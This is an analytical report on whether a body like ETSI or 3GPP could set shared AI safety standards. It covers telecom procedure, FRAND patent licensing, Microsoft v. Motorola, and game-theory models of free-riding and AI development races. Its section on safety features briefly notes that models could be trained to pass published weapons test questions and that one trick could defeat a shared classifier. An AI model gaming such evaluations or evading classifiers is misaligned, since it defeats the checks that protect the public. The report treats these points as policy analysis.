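# Could standard-setting bodies govern AI safety features the way they govern telecom standards?

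## How telecom standards are made, and what copying them for AI safety would mean

Technical standards are published specifications that let products from different makers work together, or that hold them to the same minimum quality. The companies that will have to follow a standard usually write it themselves in a standard-setting body, an organisation where companies and others agree on technical specifications. Mobile telephony relies heavily on these bodies. Apple and Samsung compete to sell phones, and Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei compete to sell network equipment, but the phones work on all of the networks because the companies build to common specifications and license the patents those specifications require.

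Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, have no such arrangement for safety. They share some industry groups and publish some of their methods, but each largely builds its own filters and tests. Could a standard-setting body spread the best filters and tests among rivals, the way telecom bodies spread a better radio protocol?

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body's tentative name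 shortens to SAFA and that it is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms. FINRA works very differently from a telecom body, so this section describes the telecom arrangement before comparing the two.

### Who sits in ETSI and 3GPP

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a not-for-profit body with about 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries. Its members include large and small companies, research bodies, universities and government organisations, according to its magazine *Enjoy!* (2024). The EU officially recognises ETSI as a European standards organisation. ETSI developed GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, which spread far beyond Europe.

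Newer generations come from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which began in 1998 with 3G and went on to specify 4G and 5G. It is not a legal entity. Its *Working Procedures* (3GPP, 2025) describe a collaboration between seven standards organisations: ETSI, one each from the United States, China, South Korea and India, and two from Japan. A company can take part only by joining one of the seven, and it commits to contribute to the work and to use the results as far as feasible. American and Chinese manufacturers so negotiate in the same working groups, regardless of relations between their governments. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, sits above 3GPP and manages radio spectrum worldwide. *Technical standards for upcoming technologies* (Digital Regulation Platform, 2025) explains that the agency draws on 3GPP's specifications for its own global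 standards.

ETSI's *Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP)* reports a central secretariat of only 20 people, alongside around 2,000 delegates, some 140 meetings and 100,000 contribution documents a year. Nearly all the experts work for competing companies. An AI body built this way would need each developer to lend safety engineers, who are presumably in short supply, to argue over drafts with rivals' engineers.

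### From a proposal to a working phone

3GPP runs on contributions from its member companies. If an equipment maker finds a way for phones to use less battery while they wait for calls, the company, rather than 3GPP's staff, has to draft a "work item", a document that sets out the task, the schedule and the specifications it would affect. At least four members must support the item, and 3GPP expects them to help with the drafting. One of three technical groups (for the radio network, for the core network and terminals, and for services and the overall system) then approves it. If nobody makes progress for about six months, the group considers dropping the item.

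By this point, rivals may have proposed competing designs. The working group chooses by consensus, which 3GPP defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interest". If the group can't reach consensus, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast. To prevent a large company with many subsidiaries from dominating the vote, 3GPP limits related companies to 16 votes in total, and to 8 through any one of the seven partner organisations. If a country's regulations require a particular option, the specification must include it, and under 3GPP's rules the groups should not debate it.

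Once the text is stable, any further edit needs a formal change request. 3GPP groups features into numbered releases and freezes the functions when a release is complete. *The 3GPP machine*, a guide to the procedure, explains that a frozen specification allows only essential corrections and edits that align it with its own release, while a closed one allows no changes. A chipmaker can then commit to a design without worrying that the requirements will change. Work on the next release starts well before the freeze and continues through it. The seven partners republish the result as regional standards, and 3GPP urges them not to change the technical content.

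Companies declare standard-essential patents, which anyone following the standard must use, while the standard is being drafted. Under ETSI (2022), a patent is essential if nobody can make compliant equipment without infringing it. The test is technical, so a patent does not count if a workable alternative exists, even one that costs far more. ETSI members must make reasonable efforts to disclose essential patents in good time, though they need not search their portfolios for them. ETSI's director-general then asks the owner for an irrevocable promise, within three months, to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. This means the owner may charge a reasonable fee, but must be ready to license companies that build to the standard and must not favour some of them over others.

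If a patent owner refuses to license before a standard is published, ETSI's general assembly looks for another technology that avoids the patent, and work on the standard stops if it finds none. After publication, the remedies are slower. Members can vote to redesign the standard around the patent, and if that fails, ETSI can ask the European Commission to act, possibly by no longer recognising the standard. ETSI will not name a fair price, because it treats licence terms as "commercial matters between the companies". The National Academies' *A Comparison of SSO Policies and Practices*, which surveyed 12 organisations, found that standard-setting bodies rarely attempt to define fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, so royalty disputes tend to end up in court.

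A finished phone goes to a laboratory for conformity assessment, which is testing, auditing or certification that shows whether a product meets a standard. A 3GPP working group writes test cases, and 3GPP's *5G device certification* (2018) describes how the Global Certification Forum, a certifier that serves network operators, drew on them for 5G. Hill's *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem* divides the tests into conformance to the standard, performance (of the antenna, for instance) and interoperability with several vendors' networks. The other main certifier, PTCRB, began as a scheme for North American operators. Under its procedure, the manufacturer files a request and picks a laboratory, which works out which tests are needed from the device's capabilities and files the paperwork afterwards. Operators share these certification schemes because none of them could check every device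 alone. The programme described in the Global Certification Forum's *3GPP Wireless Devices* covers more than 250 combinations of frequency bands.

Operators then decide which devices can use their networks. T-Mobile's *Smartphone and Tablet Certification* makes PTCRB certification mandatory for every device and adds the operator's own approval, partly to ensure that the device does not harm the network. AT&T's *PTCRB Certification* (2018) warned manufacturers that the operator also set its own limits on radio performance and might keep out a device that did not meet them. A phone that strayed further from the specification would fail without anyone having to exclude it, because the base station could not decode its signals.

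### Why companies stick to the standard

3GPP doesn't inspect or fine manufacturers, and it hardly needs to, because telephony has a strong network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) gives the example that a phone that can call many others is more useful than one that can call only phones of the same model. Cihon calls standards for such products "network standards". Companies may need an institution to help them agree on one, but afterwards they follow it out of self-interest.

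Cihon uses pollution as a contrasting case. A factory that ignores an emissions standard saves money, while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Companies need outside pressure to follow such standards, which Cihon calls "enforced standards". That pressure might come from a regulator, a customer's contract or an audited certificate that helps a company's reputation.

AI safety features are much more like pollution controls than radio protocols. A chatbot with no filter against questions about weapons answers ordinary questions just as well as one with a filter, probably costs a little less to run, and still works with other companies' systems. Cloud providers, insurers or large corporate customers could turn away uncertified models, much as T-Mobile turns away uncertified phones, but somebody would have to organize this and persuade them to lose some business over it. Telecom operators already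 had their own networks to protect. Cihon also expects adoption to get harder the further a practice is from an ordinary market transaction, and doubts that a safety standard for basic research would emerge without concerted effort by the AI community. This prediction is based on a typology, not on data about AI developers, though it fits the incentives well enough.

### Writing, certifying and policing

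People who propose a standards body for AI can mean different things by it. 3GPP writes specifications and leaves other work, such as certification, to other organizations. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is best known for testing the safety of products such as chargers and toasters and certifying those that pass with its mark. It also helps write standards, but its influence comes mostly from the mark, which retailers, insurers and building inspectors look for.

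FINRA polices its member brokerage firms by writing rules of conduct, examining the firms, and fining or expelling violators. US law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. A broker who leaves therefore loses most of their business. A voluntary AI body would lack this leverage over its members. As Stan describes the plan, SAFA would mix all three jobs by setting standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and by certifying outside auditors. Its founders had not said how they would enforce any of this.

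The jobs also differ in cost. A body that only writes specifications can manage with 20 staff because its members do the engineering and outside laboratories do the testing. The Straits Times reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose July proposal for a FINRA-like body led to the plan, expected "substantial" funding, mostly from industry. The money would pay for technical talent and computing power for large-scale testing.

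### What would go into the standard

In this report, a safety feature is a component or procedure meant to lower the risk from an AI model. Three kinds come up most often.

A classifier is a model that checks another model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks dangerous ones, such as a request for help with growing a dangerous bacterium. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves, with every model given the same tests and scored by the same rules. An interpretability tool explains a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

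Whether the telecom arrangement would suit any of these depends on four questions, and a favorable answer to one does not guarantee favorable answers to the others. For example, an evaluation suite might be easy to write down and free to copy, but rivals might still decline to run it.

To standardize a safety feature, engineers would have to specify it precisely enough for others to build it and for a laboratory to check it. Telecom standards mostly describe what a product must do. Even when a standard contains software, ETSI does not generally require a product to use that software to conform. A similar standard for AI classifiers would set a required result, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter must block on a given test, and each developer would build its own filter. A weaker developer would learn what to aim for but would not get a stronger developer's classifier. ETSI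 also treats committee papers as public unless a member marks them confidential and the chair agrees, and anything that goes into a standard stops being confidential on publication. This works for a radio protocol, but if a list of test questions about weapons were published, developers could train their models to pass the test and attackers could study what it leaves out.

FRAND promises may have little to apply to in AI safety. They attach to patents, and ETSI's definition of intellectual property excludes trade secrets. The National Academies found that many standards bodies do not expect members to disclose trade secrets, because disclosure would probably destroy the secrecy. Much of a classifier's value lies in its training data and its weights (the numbers that training produces), which a developer can keep secret. A developer could also give the classifier away, which would make FRAND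 terms unnecessary. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for the web, has favoured royalty-free licensing since 2003 because its members want its technology to spread as widely as possible.

Without a network effect to encourage them, rival developers deciding whether to adopt an AI safety feature have to weigh its cost against benefits that go largely to the public and to competitors who may have paid nothing.

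Antitrust law applies when competitors meet to agree on what they will all build or what none of them will release. 3GPP reminds participants of this at the start of every meeting of its technical groups, and it requires anyone standing for chair of one of these groups to take competition-law training. AI has no such body yet, but in September 2026 the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

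## Economic theory: why firms share a standard and why they free-ride on safety

Economists analyse both kinds of standard with game theory, a method for working out what each firm would choose given what it expects its rivals to do. The models are simple and most of their numbers are invented, so they can't predict how much AI developers would spend on safety. They are more useful for identifying what conditions must hold for rivals to adopt a safety feature voluntarily.

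### Choosing a common standard

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) describes the choice of a standard as a game between two firms that prefer different technologies. Suppose one phone maker has experience with radio design A and the other with design B. If they choose different designs, their phones can't connect to each other and each firm earns 1. If they choose the same design, the firm that prefers it earns 4, because it has a head start or collects patent royalties, and the other earns 3.

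| Payoffs (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Firm 1 uses B | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once firm 1 settles on A, firm 2 earns 3 by joining and 1 by holding out, so it joins, even though it would have preferred B. If firm 2 settles on B, firm 1 joins for the same reason. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by switching alone, so nobody has to police them. The firms still disagree about which design to adopt. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of CDMA and TDMA, two digital mobile systems that split the world market after neither prevailed. They also note that firms sometimes delay a standard because a rival is further ahead in building products for it.

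Some firms oppose a common standard even when buyers value a larger network. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who will pay more for a product when more people are on its network. If the brands are compatible, this network includes everyone's customers. A small firm gains a lot from that, but a firm with a large network or a strong reputation loses an advantage, so it tends to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit. The firms as a group also want less compatibility than would be best for society, because buyers keep part of the gain.

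An industry can also get stuck with an old standard. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that this doesn't happen if all firms want the same thing and know it. If firms are unsure what the others want, each may wait for another to move first, and they may never adopt the better standard. Meetings in a standard-setting body can help, because firms can learn each other's preferences there.

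All these results assume that users gain when other people use compatible products, which is hardly true of safety filters. A Lawfare article argues that AI products in general have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant.

### Three firms and a safety feature

Suppose three frontier developers are each deciding whether to adopt a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons. Adopting it costs a firm 3 in computing power, engineers' time and lost customers. It also makes a disaster less likely, and a disaster caused by one firm's model would hurt all three, for example by destroying public trust in AI. So suppose each adoption is worth 2 to every firm, including the one that adopts.

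If all three adopt, each firm gains 6, pays 3 and ends up with 3. If none adopts, each ends up with 0. But if two firms adopt and the third does not, the third gains 4 from its rivals' efforts and pays nothing.

| Rivals that adopt | Payoff from not adopting | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from adopting with a royalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| One | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

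In every row, the firm does better by not adopting. Adopting would cost it 3 and produce benefits of 6, but the firm would receive only 2 of the 6. All three firms therefore decline and end up with 0 each, although each would get 3 if all three adopted. This is free-riding, in which a firm benefits from others' spending on safety without paying its share. The table leaves out the public, who would probably gain more than the firms do. Including the public's gains would strengthen the case for adoption without changing any firm's decision.

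The result depends on the cost being higher than the firm's own benefit. A firm would adopt the classifier out of self-interest if a disaster in its own product would be so expensive that the classifier was worth 4 to it. A standard-setting body might also reduce the cost. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that AI developers could run joint evaluations, exchange safety methods and share computing power. If a ready-made tool cut the cost from 3 to 1.5, each firm would gain 0.5 by adopting it, even without enforcement. This is probably the best argument for the telecom arrangement, but it applies better to a cheap evaluation suite than to a classifier that has to check every answer and sometimes turns away paying customers.

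### Adding a royalty

Now suppose an outside laboratory invented the classifier and charges each adopter a royalty of 0.5. If all three firms adopt, the laboratory earns 1.5, which may be enough to justify its research. But an adopter gains 2 and pays 3 to run the classifier plus 0.5 for the licence, so its loss rises from 1 to 1.5. FRAND terms could keep the royalty low and equal for everyone, but even a free licence would leave a loss of 1. To persuade a firm through the licence price alone, the laboratory would have to pay it more than 1 to take the classifier.

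Something else has to cover the loss, such as a penalty P for firms that don't adopt or a private benefit S for firms that do. If k rivals adopt, a firm gets 2(k + 1) − 3.5 + S by adopting and 2k − P by not adopting. The 2k cancels out, so the firm adopts only if P + S is greater than 1.5, no matter how many rivals adopt.

Firms will discount a penalty they don't expect to pay. A fine of 5 with a one-in-five chance of detection costs a firm 1 on average, which is too little to deter it. If the chance is two in five, the fine costs 2 on average, which is enough. A weak test or an easily fooled auditor would therefore weaken the standard by lowering the chance of detection, even if the fine were large.

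Several institutions could supply the missing 1.5. Courts could hold a developer liable for harm that the classifier would have prevented. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company can't pay out more than it has, so liability may be least effective against the largest disasters. An insurer could charge uncertified developers at least 1.5 more, if they wanted or needed insurance. A government could buy only from adopters, which would work if its contracts were profitable enough.

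Private customers could insist on the classifier too, although Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge how safe a complex AI system is. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AI companies' business models could raise or lower customers' demand for safety. A law could also require the classifier, but Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily and that regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules.

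A voluntary standards body controls few of these rewards and penalties, but it could write the test and publish a list of who passed. Insurers, customers and courts could then act on the results.

### Free-riding on invention and on adoption

A firm free-rides on invention when it copies a rival's method without contributing to the research. If every firm expects this, few will do the research. Royalties can solve this problem because everyone who uses the method helps pay for the research.

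A firm can also free-ride on adoption, by benefiting from the lower risk that its rivals' safety features create while leaving those features out of its own models. Because it doesn't use the features, it owes no royalty on them, and a higher royalty gives it more reason not to adopt them.

The main problem in telecom is encouraging invention, because phone makers have to adopt the standard anyway and the only question is what they should pay the inventors. The inventor of a safety feature can't count on adoption. The laboratory in the example earns 1.5 if everyone adopts the feature and nothing if nobody does, so the royalty doesn't solve even the invention problem until something else secures adoption.

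It doesn't help much if one of the three developers owns the patent. That firm would collect 1 from its two rivals whether or not it ran the classifier on its own models, so it would have a reason to promote the standard but no additional reason to follow it. A standard-setting body could avoid discouraging adoption by paying inventors from a fee that all developers owed, whether or not they adopted the standard. If membership was voluntary, though, a firm could escape the fee by leaving.

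### Racing to be first

If a safety feature delays a new model, the developer may lose customers to a faster rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything.

In this model, n teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing.

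Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

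With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk for three teams to 33%. The teams gain nothing by cutting corners, because they all cut by the same amount and each still has a one-in-n chance of finishing first. With three teams and an enmity of 1, each team has a one-in-three chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster, so its expected payoff is 1/9. If a rule forced every team to choose total safety, the payoff would be 1/3. All the teams would want this rule, even though each would have an incentive to break it.

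Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If the three teams know exactly how capable they all are, the risk rises from 67% to 75%, because a leader with a close rival takes more chances. A common evaluation suite could give developers this information about each other.

These results come from a race that happens once, has a single prize and slows down firms that work on safety. Askell and colleagues think that AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and they note that late entrants often do well by learning from the leader. The Lawfare article similarly argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. Some safety features may also add little delay. For example, a developer could train a classifier while still working on the main model. The pressure to skimp on safety would then be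 weaker, but a firm could still free-ride on adoption.

More recent models allow for slower or less decisive races. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of the total to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

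Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a firm may hold back a new AI system to learn from a rival's experience. They also found that when being first is valuable, firms can instead race to the bottom, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. A shared classifier might make those technologies more alike, and a trick that got past it would work on every developer that used it.

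*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much could depend on speed. In the paper's model, three AI companies choose how much computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule sets the pace for all three, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

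Gan also tested a rule that raised the share of computing power every company devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but left them free to race. The chance of catastrophe fell to about 54%. If this is roughly right, a body that spread safety work without limiting speed would reduce the danger but leave most of it in place. Gan makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

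The precise numbers deserve little trust. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition until the companies raced at the speed the scenario assumes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that speed in the model. One company slowing down alone achieved much less than the common rule, as the three-firm game would suggest.

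*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from people who played a simplified AI race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a similar study with language models, describes the rules. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice always earns more in that round, but it adds to a risk that the company bears itself. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also reacted to what their opponent had done in the previous round. So competition affected their choices, as the race models assume. Because the risk was private, the experiment can't show whether people would free-ride on safety that protects everyone.

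### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon, and notes that firms face similar pressures. Each side learns more about the technology over time. In every period, a side can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version gives a side a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

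In one of their examples, losing is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it. Two evenly matched rivals can settle on the weaker version if the powerful one's risk is above about 20%, but both always deploy the powerful one if its risk is below about 17%. Suppose researchers cut that risk from 21% to 16%. The safety research then makes a disaster more likely, because rivals who had settled on the weaker version, with its 5% risk, switch to the powerful one, with its 16% risk.

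This effect, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, is called risk compensation. It requires rivals who are currently holding back from deploying the powerful version. Rivals who badly want to beat each other are more likely to deploy it anyway, and then any reduction in its risk helps. A large enough safety improvement helps even when rivals change their behaviour, because it outweighs the added risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial safety advance until they have made more progress.

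An AI developer might withhold a model because it gives useful advice on biological weapons. If a standards body then approved a mediocre classifier, the developer might add it and release the model. To guard against this, the standard could limit how often the complete system gives dangerous answers, so that installing the classifier would not be enough to pass.

In the same model, a rival that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If losing would do it great harm and its technology is good enough to have a chance, it may deploy early because it doesn't expect to win by waiting. A rival that is hopelessly behind tends to give up. The experiment found a similar pattern, which suggests that capable developers just behind the leaders would test a safety standard most.

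### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can push companies to neglect safety, but don't think this is inevitable. They consider two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is worth a if the other company cooperates and b if it defects. Defecting is worth c if the other company cooperates and d if it defects. A company should cooperate if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

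Askell and colleagues draw five factors from this formula. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more when all of them cooperate, lose less when they cooperate alone, gain less from exploiting a rival's restraint, and lose more if everybody defects. The researchers think regulation, liability and market pressure change these payoffs in older industries such as pharmaceuticals, and that this is why drug companies don't all race to the bottom on safety.

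Trust alone would not get firms to adopt the classifier in the three-firm game, because adopting costs a firm 1 more than it gains, whatever the others do. But suppose a firm loses 2 because customers avoid it when it is the only one without the classifier. A lone holdout then gets 2, but would get 3 by adopting. The game now has two stable outcomes, like the choice between radio designs: either all three firms adopt or none do. If a firm thinks its rivals will either both adopt or both refuse, it should adopt when the chance that they both adopt is above 50%, or above 75% with the royalty of 0.5. A standards body could help by having all three firms commit at the same time.

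Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues see as a reason for optimism. Suppose the three firms decide again every year, and all of them stop adopting permanently if anyone defects. A firm that keeps adopting gets 3 a year, while a defector gets 4 once and then nothing. A firm that values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's will keep adopting if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 4, that is, if δ is at least 0.25. The royalty raises this threshold to 0.375. If defection stays hidden for two years, the defector gets 4 in both years, and δ must be at least 0.5 even without a royalty.

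Most companies care enough about next year to meet these conditions. An AI developer that expects to win the whole market within a year or two might not. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a game that companies play only once.

The leaders could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes a deal in which a leader shares technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. An AI standards body could reserve some useful research for members that met the standard, which would give them a private benefit from adopting it.

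Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Both firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race if this risk is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

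Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by only 5% a year. Slowing down makes the pair better off only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5% a year. Each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead alone.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it can make rivals more reckless in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face no risk while they stay level with safety research, so progress in safety lets them move faster without danger. But Stafford and colleagues' rivals may deploy a technology that is safer than before and still quite dangerous.

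Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms are less likely to restrain themselves if they can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but in their model each team makes only one decision and can't respond to what others do. Fudenberg and Koh's result gives a standards body a reason to have developers run shared evaluations repeatedly and on unreleased models, while rivals still have time to respond.

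## The licensing record: what FRAND terms do and whether safety features fit them

Telecom companies have fought for thirty years over how much patent owners can charge under the FRAND promise and whom they must license. *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* (Schindler, 2024) repeats an often-cited estimate that about 75% of lawsuits over standard-essential patents involve patents declared to ETSI.

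### How ETSI arrived at a vague promise

The FRAND wording comes from American antitrust law. Pocknell and Djavaherian's *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy* traces it to 1932, when the organisation now called the American National Standards Institute decided to allow a patented design into a standard only if the owner granted rights that would "avoid monopolistic tendencies". In the 1940s and 1950s, when companies had used patents to suppress competition, US courts ordered them to license every applicant at a reasonable royalty and without discrimination. The institute borrowed this remedy, and by 1970 it was asking patent owners for the same terms before anyone had broken the law.

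In Europe, the question came up with mobile phones. The European Commission complained in 1987 that member states were running five incompatible mobile systems, and ETSI opened the following year to write common standards. Its members included manufacturers, which held patents, as well as the national telephone operators. The operators would be buying the equipment and had wanted the GSM mobile standard to be royalty-free.

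ETSI's members approved a strict patent policy in March 1993. Schindler summarises its terms as recalled by Ruud Peters, a former Philips executive who sat on ETSI's patent committee at the time. Members had to license any patent that turned out to be essential to a standard. They could hold a patent back only by naming it within 180 days after ETSI published the standard's work programme, which described the future standard in half a page at most. The policy also capped the total royalties on a standard and sent disputes to binding arbitration. Patent owners could claim money from a company that used their patents, but could not stop its sales.

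Some members feared that a competitor could propose a standard that needed one of their most valuable patents, which they would then have to license even if they had taken no part in writing the standard. Motorola, Philips, AT&T and Apple objected, and an American trade association complained to the Commission. ETSI never applied the policy. In November 1994 it adopted its present policy, which leaves FRAND terms undefined. The Commission had advised in 1992 that a more precise definition was not feasible, because fairness depends on the circumstances of each negotiation.

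People who know this history well still disagree about what ETSI's members promised. Pocknell and Djavaherian argue that ETSI wanted to comply with competition law, and that patent owners must therefore license anyone who asks, including companies that make only components. Peters remembers a narrower aim of keeping patents from blocking standards, and says everyone understood the licences to be for finished equipment. Neither account is disinterested. The first favours companies that pay royalties, and the second appears in Schindler's article on the website of Sisvel, a firm that licenses patents for their owners.

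An AI standards body that tried the 1993 approach would probably meet the same resistance. The developer with the best safety research would have the most to lose from licensing by default, and it could stay out if membership were voluntary. Companies would more readily sign a vague promise, but they would later have to argue about what it meant, perhaps in court.

### Hold-up and hold-out

The FRAND promise is supposed to prevent hold-up, in which a patent owner demands more once users are locked in. Suppose an engineer can choose between a patented radio design and an unpatented one that works equally well but costs 10 cents more per phone to build. Before the choice, the patent owner can't charge more than 10 cents. Once manufacturers have designed their chips around the patented design, switching might cost them $2 a phone, and the owner can ask for nearly that much even though the invention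 is no better than before.

A related problem is royalty stacking, in which many patent owners each charge a royalty that looks modest on its own. The National Academies' *Key Issues for SSOs in SEP Licensing* cites a count of over 23,500 patents disclosed by more than 50 organisations for GSM and its third-generation successor. If 50 owners each charged 1% of a phone's price, half the price would go on royalties. But in 2013 the National Academies' committee looked for evidence that stacking was holding back sales and found none. Many owners swapped licences instead of charging each other, and phone prices kept falling.

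In hold-out, the reverse of hold-up, a manufacturer uses the patented technology but delays paying for it and disputes each patent in turn, perhaps in several countries. The manufacturer loses little by waiting if the worst a court will do is order it to pay the royalty it would have owed anyway.

Both problems look different for AI safety features. Phone makers can't abandon a radio protocol on their own, but an AI developer that found a classifier too expensive could train another or buy a rival product. Hold-up would become a serious risk mainly if a law, an insurer or a certifier required one patented method. Hold-out can occur only when a company uses the invention, so the owner of a patented classifier has nobody to sue if developers never install it.

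### What Motorola asked for and what it got

On 21 October 2010, Motorola offered Microsoft a licence for its Wi-Fi patents at 2.25% of the price of each finished product, such as an Xbox game console. Eight days later it offered its video-compression patents at the same rate. Motorola had promised the bodies behind both standards to license on "RAND" terms, which mean the same as FRAND. On a $199 Xbox, each licence would have cost about $4.50, by the Essential Patent Blog's calculation. Microsoft was paying just under $3 for the entire Wi-Fi chip. Courthouse News put Motorola's total demand at $4 billion. Microsoft sued for breach of contract on 9 November.

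In *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2013), Judge James Robart of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington had to determine a reasonable royalty for Motorola's patents. He imagined the two companies negotiating under the FRAND promise. They would have considered how much the patents contributed to the standard and how much the standard contributed to the Xbox. They would also have considered that Microsoft might have to pay many other patent owners.

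Motorola said that 24 of its US patents were essential to Wi-Fi, but the Xbox used only 11 of them, and Robart found that each of the 11 added very little. He then looked for prices that companies had paid or proposed for similar rights, and settled on three.

| Yardstick for the Wi-Fi patents | Calculation | Cents per Xbox |
|---|---|---|
| A Wi-Fi patent pool run by Via Licensing | 10.19% of a 20-cent fee, then tripled | 6.114 |
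| A licence from ARM to Marvell, the maker of the Xbox's Wi-Fi chip | 1% of a chip price of $3 to $4 | 3.5 |
| A valuation that consultants made for Motorola in 2003 | 0.1% of a $200 console, divided by 25 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 3.471 |

In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together for a single fee and share the income. Robart estimated that Motorola would have owned 10.19% of the Wi-Fi pool if the other companies with identified patents had joined too. That share of the 20-cent fee comes to 2.038 cents. He tripled this amount because a pool member also gets to use the other members' patents, and he valued this access at twice the royalties.

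The consultants had assumed that Motorola's patents made up 25% of the value of Wi-Fi. Robart thought this was at least 25 times too high and reduced their figure accordingly. For the video patents he relied on one successful pool, which gave 0.185 cents per unit in royalties. He tripled this, as before, to get 0.555 cents.

Motorola had therefore asked for about 130 times the court's rate for Wi-Fi and about 800 times the court's rate for video. A jury later found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.5 million. Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Upholds First District Court Determination of FRAND Licensing Rate* (2015) reports that the appeals court upheld both the verdict and Robart's rates in July 2015, nearly five years after Motorola's letters.

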